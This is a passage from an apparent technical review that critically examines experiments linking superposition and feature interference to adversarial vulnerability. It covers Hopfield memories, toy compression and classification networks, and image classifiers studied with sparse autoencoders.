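More recent experiments test whether a memory can restore an attacked image. In *Robust Auto-associative Memory via Convolutional Restricted Hopfield Networks*, Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2026) compress each image into a short code, round every number in the code to +1 or −1, and correct the rounded code with a Hopfield-type network that has hidden layers. In 2025, the same group reported that a simpler version without the compression resisted adversarial attacks.

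Lin and colleagues stored up to 500 colour photographs and compared their restricted Hopfield network with a modern Hopfield network and a predictive coding network. The modern Hopfield network weights stored items as attention does, and the predictive coding network recalls an image by repeatedly reducing its prediction errors. With 100 stored images and a PGD attack, the mean squared error of the restored image was 0.006 for the restricted Hopfield network, 0.125 for the modern Hopfield network and 0.130 for the predictive coding network. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is easily visible.

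But Lin and colleagues computed the attacks on a separate autoencoder, not on any of these three networks, because gradients through repeated recall are less stable. Testing this way can make a network look more robust than it is. Krotov and Hopfield's network with n = 30 resisted 97% of attacks designed for another network but almost none of those designed for it.

Lin and colleagues also proved that, with suitable weights, a step of recall never makes a change to the state larger. The proof does not cover the rounding before recall. Rounding turns a number just below zero into −1 and a number just above zero into +1, so a tiny change to the image can become a change of 2 in the code. The Hopfield part helped against other kinds of damage. For example, with 500 stored images and strong random noise, removing it raised the error from 0.11 to 0.31. Lin and colleagues did not report the same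 comparison for adversarial attacks.

### Guarantees for dense memories with chosen errors

Gaikwad (2026), in *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory*, tries to prove how many chosen errors a dense memory can correct. The proof makes two assumptions about every state whose overlap with the target is at least γ:

- The state's overlap with any other pattern is at most β, which is smaller than γ.
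- The total crosstalk on any unit is smaller than γ^(n−1), the weakest signal in this region.

The result depends mostly on the second assumption. If crosstalk is always weaker than the signal, every unit's field has the correct sign, so updating each unit once restores the whole pattern.

Showing that real sets of patterns satisfy these assumptions is harder when an attacker chooses the state. For random patterns, Gaikwad assumes that the state is independent of every pattern except the target. An attacker who knows the patterns can break this independence. With γ = 0.6, the attacker may flip 20% of the bits, and can choose them all from the bits where the target differs from one rival pattern. The overlap with the rival then rises from about 0 to 0.4. For 1,000 units, Gaikwad assumes that this overlap stays below 0.33, and the limit shrinks as the network grows.

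Gaikwad also ran simulations with n = 3. Each trial started from an overlap of 0.6 with the target. In each of ten rounds, an adversary flipped correct bits amounting to a fixed share of all bits, and the network then had one sweep to recover. The "strong" adversary flipped the units with the smallest margins first, while the "weak" one chose at random among vulnerable units. The measured threshold is the share of flipped bits at which half of the trials failed.

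| Units | Patterns | Limit in the theorem | Formula for large networks | Formula with measured overlaps | Measured threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,250 | 15.7% | 28.5% | 7.6% | 16% |
| 500 | 2,500 | 14.7% | 27.0% | 7.2% | 14% |
| 500 | 5,000 | 12.7% | 24.0% | 6.4% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 15.7% | 28.5% | 13.2% | 18% |

The simulations tested two formulas other than the theorem's. The formula for large networks greatly overestimates robustness, while the one that uses the largest measured overlap between stored patterns underestimates it in all four cases. The theorem's limit, ½(1/n − 2(n − 1)P/N^(n−1)), is higher than the measured threshold in the second and third rows, so at least half of the trials there failed at attack sizes that the theorem would allow if its assumptions held. The proof supports only a limit (1 − γ) times as large, about 5% to 6% here, which is consistent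 with the measurements.

Both adversaries had the same threshold in every row. Gaikwad concludes that the edge of the basin of attraction matters more than the choice of bits. But the "strong" adversary chooses units that are easy to flip, without considering how each flip affects the other units. A better attack would again flip only bits at which the target differs from one rival. Each 1% of flipped bits then lowers the overlap with the target by 0.02 and raises the overlap with the rival by 0.02. If the overlaps start at 0.6 and 0, they become equal once 15% of the bits are flipped. In a network with 5,000 patterns and 1,000 units, some rival will start with an overlap of about 0.12, which reduces the required flips to about 12% of the bits. The measured threshold of 18% therefore overstates the network's robustness to an attacker who knows the patterns.

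Raising the power n suppresses the influence of the many patterns that match the state weakly, but it does not help against this attack. Two patterns that overlap equally with the state have equal influence for every n, so the midpoint between them does not move. The ordinary Hopfield network's limit of 25% chosen errors therefore still applies.

The midpoint is much closer for similar patterns. Gaikwad stored black-and-white versions of photographs from CIFAR-10, some of which overlapped by 0.8 or more. With ten images, the network recovered nearly all of them even when 45% of the bits were wrong. With 100 images, it recovered 53% of them when only 10% of the bits were wrong, and with 1,000 images it recovered almost none. By the formula for random patterns, a network of this size with n = 3 could store about 25,000.

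## Experiments in toy networks where superposition can be set

Testing the weak claim, that crosstalk alone can make a network easy to attack, requires knowing the network's features and varying how much they overlap. This is possible in small networks trained on synthetic data, but not yet in image classifiers. In these toy networks, the attacker can also set the features directly, because each number in the input is a feature or direct evidence for one.

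### Vulnerability and features per dimension

Elhage and colleagues ran the first such test. Their network compresses a list of features x into a shorter vector h = Wx and then approximates the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The columns of W are the feature directions, and the matrix WᵀW contains all the overlaps between them that an attacker can use.

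Elhage and colleagues controlled superposition by varying the sparsity of the features in the data, since networks trained on sparser features represent more of them. They counted the represented features by summing the squared lengths of the columns of W, which are close to 1 for represented features and close to 0 for ignored ones. They then divided this sum by the number of dimensions to get the features per dimension.

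The attacks could change the input by up to 10% of the average input's length. Gradient descent struggled to find such attacks when the data were very sparse, because the ReLUs were at zero 99% of the time and passed back no gradient when they were. The experiments therefore used WᵀW to calculate the best attack on each feature and kept the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. More training data would not necessarily reduce the vulnerability, because superposition can remain the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data.

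Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks on data whose density, the probability that a feature is present, ranged from 1 down to 0.1. With the original attack, vulnerability and features per dimension correlated at about 0.99. Geometry alone predicts a close relationship, since the gain of √(M/d) derived earlier depends only on the number of features per dimension. That calculation ignored thresholds, but the experiment shows that the thresholds these networks learned did not prevent the attack.

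Gorton and Lewis used a different attack for their main results because the original one targets a single readout and may not do the most damage to the whole reconstruction. They added a little noise to the input, to avoid the problem with zero gradients, and then took one step along the gradient. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, but it dropped sharply where features formed opposite pairs. They did not expect this drop, and conjecture that some arrangements of features are safer than others even when the number of features per dimension is the same.

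### What else changes with sparsity

Making the data sparser changes the allowed size of the attack as well as the overlap. At a density of 1, all 100 features are present and the average input has a length of about 5.8, so the attack can have a length of 0.58. At a density of 0.1, only about ten features are present and the attack can have a length of about 0.18. Gorton and Lewis measured vulnerability relative to the network trained at a density of 1, which has no superposition. With 20 dimensions, that network can represent only about 20 of the 100 features, so it makes large errors even without an attack.

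Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that the networks are tested on different data, but argue that this should weaken the trend. With fewer features present, fewer ReLUs are open, so sparse networks should be harder to attack. The shorter attacks on sparse data support their argument if damage means the absolute increase in error. If damage is measured relative to the error without an attack, the difference in data could instead strengthen the trend, because networks trained on sparse data make smaller errors to begin with. A cleaner test would change the overlap while keeping the data the same.

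### Adversarial training and dropped features

Adversarial training comes closer to such a test. Gorton and Lewis trained a second set of networks at the same densities, with equal weight on ordinary and attacked inputs. At a given density, these networks had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable than the first set. They also compared one ordinary and one robust network in detail. The mean interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network, where attacked inputs activated many interfering features, compared with only a few in the robust network.

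Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition reduces robustness and that training for robustness reduces superposition. However, they trained and tested the networks with the same kind of one-step attack, so the gain in robustness might be smaller against a stronger attack. Elhage and colleagues had also briefly tried adversarial training. It reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks with a norm 80% of the input's.

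A network can reduce superposition by rearranging its features or by representing fewer of them. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, found evidence that adversarial training reduces it the second way in the same kind of network. At four sparsity levels between 0.78 and 0.90, adversarially trained networks ignored more features than ordinary ones. Elimadi chose this range because the difference was consistent there.

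In a second experiment, Elimadi multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level. At the two highest levels, the ordinary networks kept all 100.

Elimadi argues that the weak features are "non-robust" and interfere with the others. But the networks could have benefited from dropping them even without interference. In this experiment, an attack of 10% of the average input's length has a length of about 1, while a weak feature is never stronger than 0.2. Such an attack could therefore erase or fake a weak feature even if the feature had a dimension to itself.

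Dropping features also reduces the mean interference automatically. A network that goes from 100 features to 70 keeps 49% of its original feature pairs. If pairs with a dropped feature count as zero, the average over all the original pairs falls by about half, even if the remaining features overlap as much as before. The lower interference in robust networks could therefore be a by-product of representing fewer features, and these experiments do not show that it causes the robustness.

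The reduction is not universal either. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) measures features in image classifiers and reports that adversarial training tends to increase their number in networks with more capacity.

### A classification task with known answers

The networks described so far reconstruct their input, so an attack can make the reconstruction worse but cannot produce a wrong class. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the paper discussed in earlier sections, uses a classification task instead. The input has M groups of numbers, one per class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. Most of the numbers are zero, and the rest are random values between 0 and 1.

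The network compresses the input x into d dimensions, h = Ex, and computes a score for each class, z_c = w_c·h. In training, it learns nearly the same direction for all the numbers in a group, and the readout w_c points in that direction too. If d is smaller than M, the class directions have to overlap.

This task makes it easy to check whether an attack has fooled the network. After each attack, Stevinson and colleagues add up the groups again and count the attack as a success only if the network's answer has changed and the right answer has not.

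For example, a network can store three numbers, one for each class, in a plane along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1)/√2. For the input (0.9, 1, 0), the scores are 0.90, 1.00 and −0.07, so the network correctly chooses class 2. If an attacker raises the third number from 0 to 0.1, the scores become 0.97, 0.93 and 0.03, and the network chooses class 1, although the second number is still the largest. The attack works because the third direction overlaps positively with the first and negatively with the second.

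### The formula for the best attack

Suppose an attacker wants to turn class a into class b with a change δ of length at most ε. The change raises the margin z_b − z_a by

(w_b − w_a)·Eδ = g·δ, where g = Eᵀ(w_b − w_a).

For a given length of δ, this is largest when δ points along g, so the best attack of length ε is δ = εg/|g|. If vᵢ is the direction in which the network stores input i, the attack changes that input in proportion to vᵢ·(w_b − w_a). In the three-class example, the best attack from class 2 to class 1 changes the inputs in the proportions 1, −1 and √2. The largest change is to the third input, which belongs to neither class, so an attack can look arbitrary even though the overlaps determine it exactly.

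Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with the attacks that PGD found. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30. Random changes had a similarity of about 0. In the two larger settings, the result was the same for networks with a ReLU on the class scores. With 90 classes, an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs reached a similarity of 0.79, and a random search called Square Attack reached 0.55. They conclude that PGD systematically exploits superposition.

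This conclusion does not follow from the match. The vector g is the gradient of the margin with respect to the input. In a linear network, this gradient is the same for every input, so an attack that follows it will almost inevitably find g. That is true for any matrix E and any readouts, whether or not the class directions overlap. If the class directions are all at right angles, g raises the inputs of class b and lowers those of class a.

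An independent replication in 2026 confirmed this. It found similarities of 1.00 in all three settings, probably because PGD continued after the answer first changed. With as many dimensions as classes, the attacks matched the formula just as precisely but failed. The replication also found that, with 6 classes, random changes that happened to fool the network had a similarity of 0.64 with the best attack, so any successful attack tends to point partly in that direction.

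Another of Stevinson and colleagues' tests has the same weakness. They kept one class direction at right angles to all the others, and attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs. The formula implies this result, because it multiplies each change by an overlap that is now zero.

The formula gives the direction of the best attack in any linear network. Overlap determines whether a change in that direction can alter the network's answer without altering the correct answer, and testing this requires measuring robustness.

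### Robustness at different widths

When the network had as many dimensions as classes, Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attack of any tested size in 1,000 attempts. A network that gives each class its own dimension can rank the classes by their true sums, in which case any change to the input that alters its answer also alters the correct answer.

They also varied the number of classes in networks with two and five dimensions. The table gives the robust accuracy for attacks of size 0.2 and the replication results.

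| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, Stevinson and colleagues | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, Stevinson and colleagues | 5 dimensions, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

Robust accuracy falls in every column as the classes become more crowded, but the networks still do well on ordinary inputs. In the replication, a network with six classes in two dimensions classified 99.8% of ordinary inputs correctly, but only about half under attack. The high accuracy on ordinary inputs fits premise 3, that crosstalk does little harm there.

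Adding classes also makes the task harder in another way, because the two largest sums tend to be closer together when there are more groups. This cannot create adversarial examples by itself, since a network without overlap can rank any number of sums correctly. But the same interference does more damage when the gap is smaller, so the effect of overlap may look larger in the columns than it is.

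Comparing the columns largely avoids this problem. Stevinson and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 87.2% with 10 classes in five dimensions, compared with 11.1% with 8 classes in two dimensions. In the replication, the figures were 70.5% and 18.7%. In both studies, the network with fewer classes per dimension was much more robust, although it had more classes to tell apart. Both networks are linear, so linearity cannot explain the difference.

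The exact figures depend on the training and the attack. The replication trained its networks for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000, and its report attributes the higher robustness in two dimensions to this longer training. It also used a stronger attack, with random starting points, larger steps and five restarts. The paper describes these settings, but according to the replication, the released code omits them. That omission may explain why several of the original figures for five dimensions are higher.

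Stevinson and colleagues also conclude that wider networks are more robust at the same number of classes per dimension. In the replication, however, the wider network was less robust with two classes per dimension, about equally robust with three and more robust with four.

An attack of size 0.2 is also fairly large for this task. In the smallest networks, nearly every input has only one nonzero number, which averages 0.5. The results therefore do not show that imperceptible changes would be enough.

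These experiments establish the weak claim for a network whose features the attacker can set. For the same kind of task, attacks fail when every class has its own dimension and often succeed when classes have to share dimensions. In a linear network, however, having too few dimensions is the same condition as having overlapping class directions. Shi and colleagues therefore note that widening the network changes its capacity as well as removing the overlap. They consider it an open question whether reducing overlap at a fixed width can improve robustness without harming performance.

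Stevinson and colleagues argue that the arrangement matters at a fixed width, but they do not test this with a robustness experiment. In the three-class example, the third direction could be (1, 1)/√2 instead of (1, −1)/√2. The network would still have three classes in a plane, but raising the third number would raise the first two scores equally, so it could no longer change which of those two classes scores higher. The drop in vulnerability for opposite pairs also suggests that arrangement matters, but Gorton and Lewis did not vary the arrangement independently of the data.

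### Correlated features and attacks that transfer

An attack designed for one network often fools another, and Stevinson and colleagues use the toy task to study why. They first proved that two networks have the same best attacks if one's directions are a rotated copy of the other's. If a rotation Q turns E into QE and each readout w_c into Qw_c, then

(QE)ᵀ(Qw_b − Qw_a) = EᵀQᵀQ(w_b − w_a) = Eᵀ(w_b − w_a),

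because QᵀQ is the identity matrix.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data. In the first, all numbers were independent. In the second, the classes came in pairs whose inputs were active together. In the third, the classes formed a circle, and neighbours were often active together. They compared two networks by correlating the networks' tables of cosine similarities between class directions.

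| Data | Similarity of arrangements, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | Similarity of arrangements, 90 classes in 30 dimensions | Attacks that transfer, 7 classes in 2 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5% |
| Paired | 0.47 | 0.25 | 33% |
| Circular | 0.92 | 0.80 | 98% |

The replication found the same trend, with different magnitudes for paired and circular data.

Similar arrangements lead to shared attacks, again almost by mathematical necessity. Two linear networks related by a rotation compute the same scores for every input, so they make the same mistakes. The more informative finding is that correlations in the data lead separately trained networks to similar arrangements. The low transfer for independent data also fits the unrelated interference weights that Olah and colleagues found in separately trained copies of a toy network.

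Stevinson and colleagues explain the similar arrangements by interference avoidance, meaning that training places features that are often active together so that they interfere with each other as little as possible. With paired data, for instance, training put the two features in each pair at right angles.

This explanation holds only if the network has enough room for the features. Elhage and colleagues had found that correlated features tend to lie at right angles, failing that side by side, and failing that merged into one direction. They trained networks on three pairs of features in two dimensions, with both features of a pair always present together. When each pair was present on at most 5% of inputs, the six directions formed a hexagon, with partners next to each other. When each was present on 25% to 50% of inputs, every pair merged into a single direction, so the network represented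 the sum of the two features and discarded their difference.

The replication found the same collapse in the classification task, where it varied how often one partner was active when the other was. In wide networks, the partners' directions stayed nearly perpendicular however strongly the partners were correlated. In narrow networks, the directions moved closer as the correlation increased, until each pair shared one direction. When two classes share a direction, the network cannot determine which has the larger sum, so it makes mistakes between them even without an attacker.

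## Experiments in trained image classifiers

Premise 5 is harder to test in a network trained on photographs than in the toy networks, because the features are known only in the last layer, called the head. Researchers can read the direction for each class from the head's weights, but they have to estimate the features of earlier layers with sparse autoencoders.

### Class directions in a narrowed network

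Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. They inserted a bottleneck, a layer with only a few dimensions, just before the head. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they trained five networks at each bottleneck width of 2, 3, 5 and 10. With two dimensions, the average size of the overlap between two classes was 0.61, the same as for ten directions spaced evenly around a circle. With ten dimensions, it was 0.12.

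They then tested whether these overlaps predict how an attack affects classes other than its source and target. One attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". For each successful attack from class s to class t, they compared two lists of numbers, with one entry per class:

- The input profile has the entries g_c·δ, where δ is the change to the pixels and g_c is the gradient of the score of class c. Each entry estimates how much the attack raises that score.
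- The head profile has the entries w_c·(w_t − w_s), where w_c is the direction of class c. An entry is positive if class c overlaps more with the target than with the source.

They left out the source and target classes, whose scores the attack changes by design, and correlated the remaining entries.

| Data set | Classes | 0.2 dimensions per class | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
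| STL-10 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The correlation falls in every row as the bottleneck widens. It also falls for other designs on CIFAR-10, from 0.80 to 0.33 for ResNet-50 and from 0.70 to 0.15 for MLP-Mixer. ResNet-50 classified at least 94.5% of ordinary images correctly at every width, so a loss of accuracy in narrow networks cannot explain the trend.

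Stevinson and colleagues conclude that attacks on these networks systematically exploit interference. However, some of the correlation follows from how they defined the two profiles. The gradient g_c reaches the pixels through w_c, so each entry of the input profile equals w_c·u, where u is, to first order, the movement that the attack causes in the bottleneck. Both profiles therefore project the same class directions, one onto u and the other onto w_t − w_s. In a plane with evenly spaced classes, the correlation between the profiles is roughly the cosine of the angle between u and w_t − w_s. If u pointed in a random direction within 90° of w_t − w_s, the average correlation would still be about 0.64.

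At a width of ten, the geometry instead forces the correlation to be low, because the head profile hardly varies. Ten equally separated directions have an overlap of −0.11 with one another, close in size to the measured 0.12. Every other class then overlaps about equally with the source and the target, so its entry in the head profile is close to zero.

The high correlations show that successful attacks move the bottleneck activations roughly along w_t − w_s, even though the change must first pass through many nonlinear layers. But they don't measure how easily an attack succeeds.

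### Robust accuracy at each width

If overlapping class directions made these networks fragile, widening the bottleneck should make them more robust. The appendix to the study by Stevinson and colleagues has the figures to check this. They attacked the CIFAR-10 networks with pixel changes of up to 2/255, or two intensity steps in an 8-bit image. They also tested them on 15 common kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise.

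| Bottleneck width | Average overlap | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on corrupted images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Robust accuracy rises only slightly as the average overlap falls by a factor of five, and this improvement disappears after adjusting for accuracy on ordinary images. Of the images that each network classified correctly before the attack, about 20% were still classified correctly after it at a width of two, compared with 15% at a width of ten. By this measure, the network with the most overlap was slightly more robust than the others.

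Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to answer a different objection, that narrow networks are fragile because they have less capacity. They argue that lower capacity should reduce robust accuracy along with accuracy on corrupted images. Robust accuracy stays flat instead, which they consider consistent with a "targeted geometric mechanism". But overlap in the head doesn't explain the flat robust accuracy any better. Giving every class its own dimension eliminated successful attacks in their toy task, but left the vision transformer with a robust accuracy of 13.8%.

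An attack of 2/255 succeeds on most images at every width, so a weaker attack might reveal differences between widths. The narrowest network also misclassifies so many ordinary images that those it gets right may be unusually easy. ResNet-50 would allow a fairer comparison because its accuracy is nearly constant, but Stevinson and colleagues report only correlations and overlaps for it. Still, the results are evidence that overlapping class directions are not the main weakness of these transformers, though interference in earlier layers could be.

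### Weight decay and pretraining

Training can confine activations to a few dimensions even without a bottleneck. Stevinson and colleagues trained more CIFAR-10 transformers with different strengths of weight decay, the penalty on large weights. As they raised the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the two profiles rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

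They warn that standard regularization may therefore create adversarial vulnerabilities. The correlation alone cannot support this warning, because it changed greatly in the bottleneck networks while robust accuracy barely changed. They do not report robust accuracy for the networks with weight decay.

A test with a pretrained network also limits how far the results apply. In the networks trained from scratch, similar classes such as cats and dogs had similar directions, and this arrangement recurred across training runs. Stevinson and colleagues then took a larger transformer pretrained on about 15 million photographs, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 and added the same bottleneck. It classified nearly all images correctly, but its class directions were about equally spaced, and their order varied randomly between runs. They suggest that the original arrangement reflected which classes the networks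 found hard to tell apart. A pretrained network seldom confuses the classes, so its head has no such pattern to learn.

### The problem of estimating features

Measuring superposition in earlier layers would require a list of the network's features, their directions, and a standard for how accurately each feature must be readable. Sparse autoencoders supply candidate directions, but Shi and colleagues collect several results showing that these can be unreliable. In one test on artificial data with known features, an autoencoder explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of 3,200 true directions. A different way of generating the data and matching the directions gave almost complete recovery. In a test with chess positions, autoencoders scored 0.48 for coverage of known features, while readouts trained to detect each feature scored 0.98 on the same activations.

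The number of features is also uncertain. An autoencoder with a larger dictionary can split one feature into several narrower ones, and there is no established rule for choosing the dictionary size. Researchers have therefore looked for indirect signs of superposition. The two main attempts to connect these signs with robustness appear to have reached opposite conclusions.

### Reconstruction of robust networks

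Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. One network was trained normally, and the others were adversarially trained against attacks of length 1, 3 or 5. Networks trained against different attacks produce somewhat different ranges of activation values, so Gorton and Lewis rescaled the activations. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the output of the networks' four main stages.

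The autoencoders could use only 8, 16 or 32 features to reconstruct each activation vector. With the same number of features, they consistently reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign that robust networks have less superposition. They reason that with more superposition, an autoencoder has more features to learn, more of them are active on each image, and weak features are harder to distinguish from interference. They write that they have no other hypothesis for why the error would be lower.

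Reconstruction error can differ between two layers even when neither has any superposition. Suppose each layer stores 512 features at right angles to one another, and each image activates eight equally strong features in the first layer and 16 in the second. An autoencoder limited to eight features can reconstruct the first layer perfectly, but it misses half of the squared length of every vector in the second. Lower reconstruction error may therefore mean only that fewer features are active at once. Adversarial training could have this effect, since adversarially trained networks in Elimadi's toy experiments dropped their weak features. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has tested such alternative explanations for the reconstruction results.

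### Features activated by attacks

Gorton and Lewis also counted the autoencoder features active on ordinary and attacked images, averaging each count over 100,000 images. They reasoned that an attack exploiting interference should activate more features.

| Layer of ResNet-18 | Ordinary images | Single-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
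| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

In the last stage, PGD activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary images, whereas the single-step attack activated only 2% more. Gorton and Lewis suggest that PGD exploits interference that builds up from layer to layer. This fits their theory, but they do not report how large the attacks were or how often each kind fooled the network. If the single-step attacks often succeeded, an attack can fool the network without activating many extra features in the last stage.

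The increase under PGD could also come from stronger activations. PGD keeps raising the loss after the network's answer has changed, which may produce much stronger activations than any ordinary image does. In the earlier example with 10,000 random directions, doubling the strength of the 20 active features would raise the number of false readouts from about two to about 380, even though nobody chose those features to interfere. In this example, more active features are therefore evidence of more crosstalk, but not that an attacker arranged it.

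Random noise of the same size as the attack and unusual but unaltered photographs would both be useful controls, but Gorton and Lewis tested neither. Stevinson and colleagues compared attacks with random noise in CLIP, a vision transformer trained to match images with captions. They used autoencoders with 49,152 features and 10,000 pairs of original and successfully attacked images. Replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction restored the right answer for 1% to 2% of the attacked images in three of the tested layers and for 11% in the last, so the estimated features preserved most of the attack's effect. Random noise changed the network's answer for only 2% of the images. Stevinson and colleagues published the feature counts only as histograms, and they describe this part of their work as preliminary.

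There is clearer evidence that unusual images activate different features even without an attack. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained autoencoders on several layers of a vision transformer and a ResNet-50. For each new image, they compared the active features with the average features of the class the network predicted. Images from unfamiliar data sets matched these averages less well than ordinary test images. Given one random image of each kind, this comparison identified the unfamiliar one about 92% of the time for the transformer and 90% for ResNet-50. Corrupted photographs also activated unusual features, especially in earlier layers.

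A change in which features are active is therefore not specific to adversarial attacks. An increase in the number of active features might be, but Karmacharya and colleagues could not test this because the autoencoders they used always keep a fixed number active.

### Effective features

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, published in December 2025, Bereska and colleagues proposed a different measure. They add up how strongly each autoencoder feature responds over many images and divide by the total for all features. This gives each feature i a share pᵢ, and the shares add up to 1. The number of effective features F is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, and dividing it by the number of neurons N gives the degree of superposition ψ:

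F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

ψ = F/N

If four features each have a share of 25%, F is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. So the measure gives less weight to features that are rare or weak.

Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the minimum number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, so a ψ above 1 indicates superposition. The second example shows that this interpretation is not literally true. Four independent features need four dimensions to avoid overlapping, however unequal their shares are. In a layer with three neurons, at least two of the features would have to overlap, yet ψ would be only 0.85.

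The measure worked well in toy networks. Bereska and colleagues trained 100 networks to compress 20 features into five dimensions. Their autoencoder estimates of ψ had a correlation of 0.94 with values calculated from the networks' weights. In another test, F stopped growing as the dictionary got larger if the autoencoder's sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty, F kept growing at every size tested because the autoencoder split features into smaller and smaller parts. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare networks under identical settings.

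### Adversarial training can add features

Elhage and colleagues' account suggests that adversarial training should reduce superposition. To test this, Bereska and colleagues trained several kinds of network against PGD attacks of different strengths, using MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing, harder to classify than digits) and CIFAR-10. They varied task difficulty by using between two and ten classes, and network capacity by changing the width.

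| Networks and data | Effective features after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Small networks, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 2 classes | Up to twice as many |
| Small networks, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 10 classes | Up to 60% fewer |
| One hidden layer with 8 units or filters, MNIST | Fewer, whatever the number of classes |
| One hidden layer with 512 units or 64 filters, MNIST | More, even with 10 classes |
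| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, early layers | Up to 50% fewer |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, last two stages | Up to four times as many |
| ResNet-18 at a quarter of the usual width, last two stages | No increase |

Easier tasks and wider networks favoured an increase, while harder tasks and narrower networks favoured a decrease. Fashion-MNIST, for example, led to larger decreases than MNIST. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, whereas one without it has to drop some features.

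Several details do not fit this explanation neatly. With three classes, mild adversarial training often increased the number of effective features and stronger training reduced it. Some fully connected networks had fewer effective features with two classes than with three. For the overall results on ResNet-18, Bereska and colleagues weighted each layer by its number of parameters, so the overall increase mainly reflects the late stages, which hold most of the parameters.

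The autoencoders may also account for some of the differences. Bereska and colleagues used the same sparsity penalty for every network and, unlike Gorton and Lewis, do not describe rescaling the activations. If adversarial training doubles the size of the activations, the reconstruction error grows fourfold but the sparsity penalty only twofold. The penalty then has half its previous influence, so more features can remain active. The feature count also grew with the dictionary when the penalty was weak.

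Even so, the results are evidence against the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. It is less clear how much robustness each network gained, because Bereska and colleagues report feature counts instead of robust accuracies. They call the exact causal connection between superposition and robustness an open question.

### Two measures of the same networks

The findings on ResNet-18 seem to conflict, because Gorton and Lewis infer less superposition after adversarial training, whereas Bereska and colleagues find more effective features in the late stages. The tasks may explain the difference. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so a network of similar size has much less spare capacity on ImageNet. On Bereska and colleagues' account, this should make it more likely to lose features.

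But both findings could also be true of a single network, because reconstruction with a fixed number of features depends mainly on how many are active on each image, while the number of effective features depends on how evenly the network uses its features over the whole data set. Suppose each image activates 40 out of 400 equally common features before adversarial training, and 10 out of 1,000 afterwards. An autoencoder limited to 16 features would reconstruct the network's activations better after training, but the number of effective features would rise from 400 to 1,000.

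The network could also become less prone to crosstalk on ordinary images but more exposed to one kind of attack. If the features have random directions and the number of dimensions stays the same, typical crosstalk depends on the number of active features and would halve. But an attacker who could change every feature, with a limit on the total length of the change, would gain by a factor of √(1,000/400), or about 1.6.

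Neither measure includes the overlaps between feature directions, which determine how badly features can interfere. The same number of features in the same number of dimensions can allow very different amounts of crosstalk, as the earlier comparison of random directions with opposite pairs showed. The number of effective features also gives little weight to rare features, which an attacker can choose to activate. Suppose a layer has 100 common features and 900 others that each contribute a thousandth as much activation. It has about 107 effective features, but an attacker may be able to use all 1,000.

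Robustness also depends on how strongly pixels affect the features. If adversarial training doubles the number of features, the factor √(M/d) grows by 41%. If it also halves the effect that a pixel change of a given size can have on the features, the attack becomes about 29% weaker. A network can therefore have more superposition and still be more robust, even if attacks exploit crosstalk.

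## Other explanations of adversarial examples

A classifier can be easy to attack even without overlapping features. Researchers have proposed several other causes of adversarial examples, most of which could operate alongside crosstalk: small changes that add up in a linear model, predictive but brittle features in the data, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, and weights that amplify a few directions. These explanations account for many of the same observations, so few existing experiments can distinguish between them.

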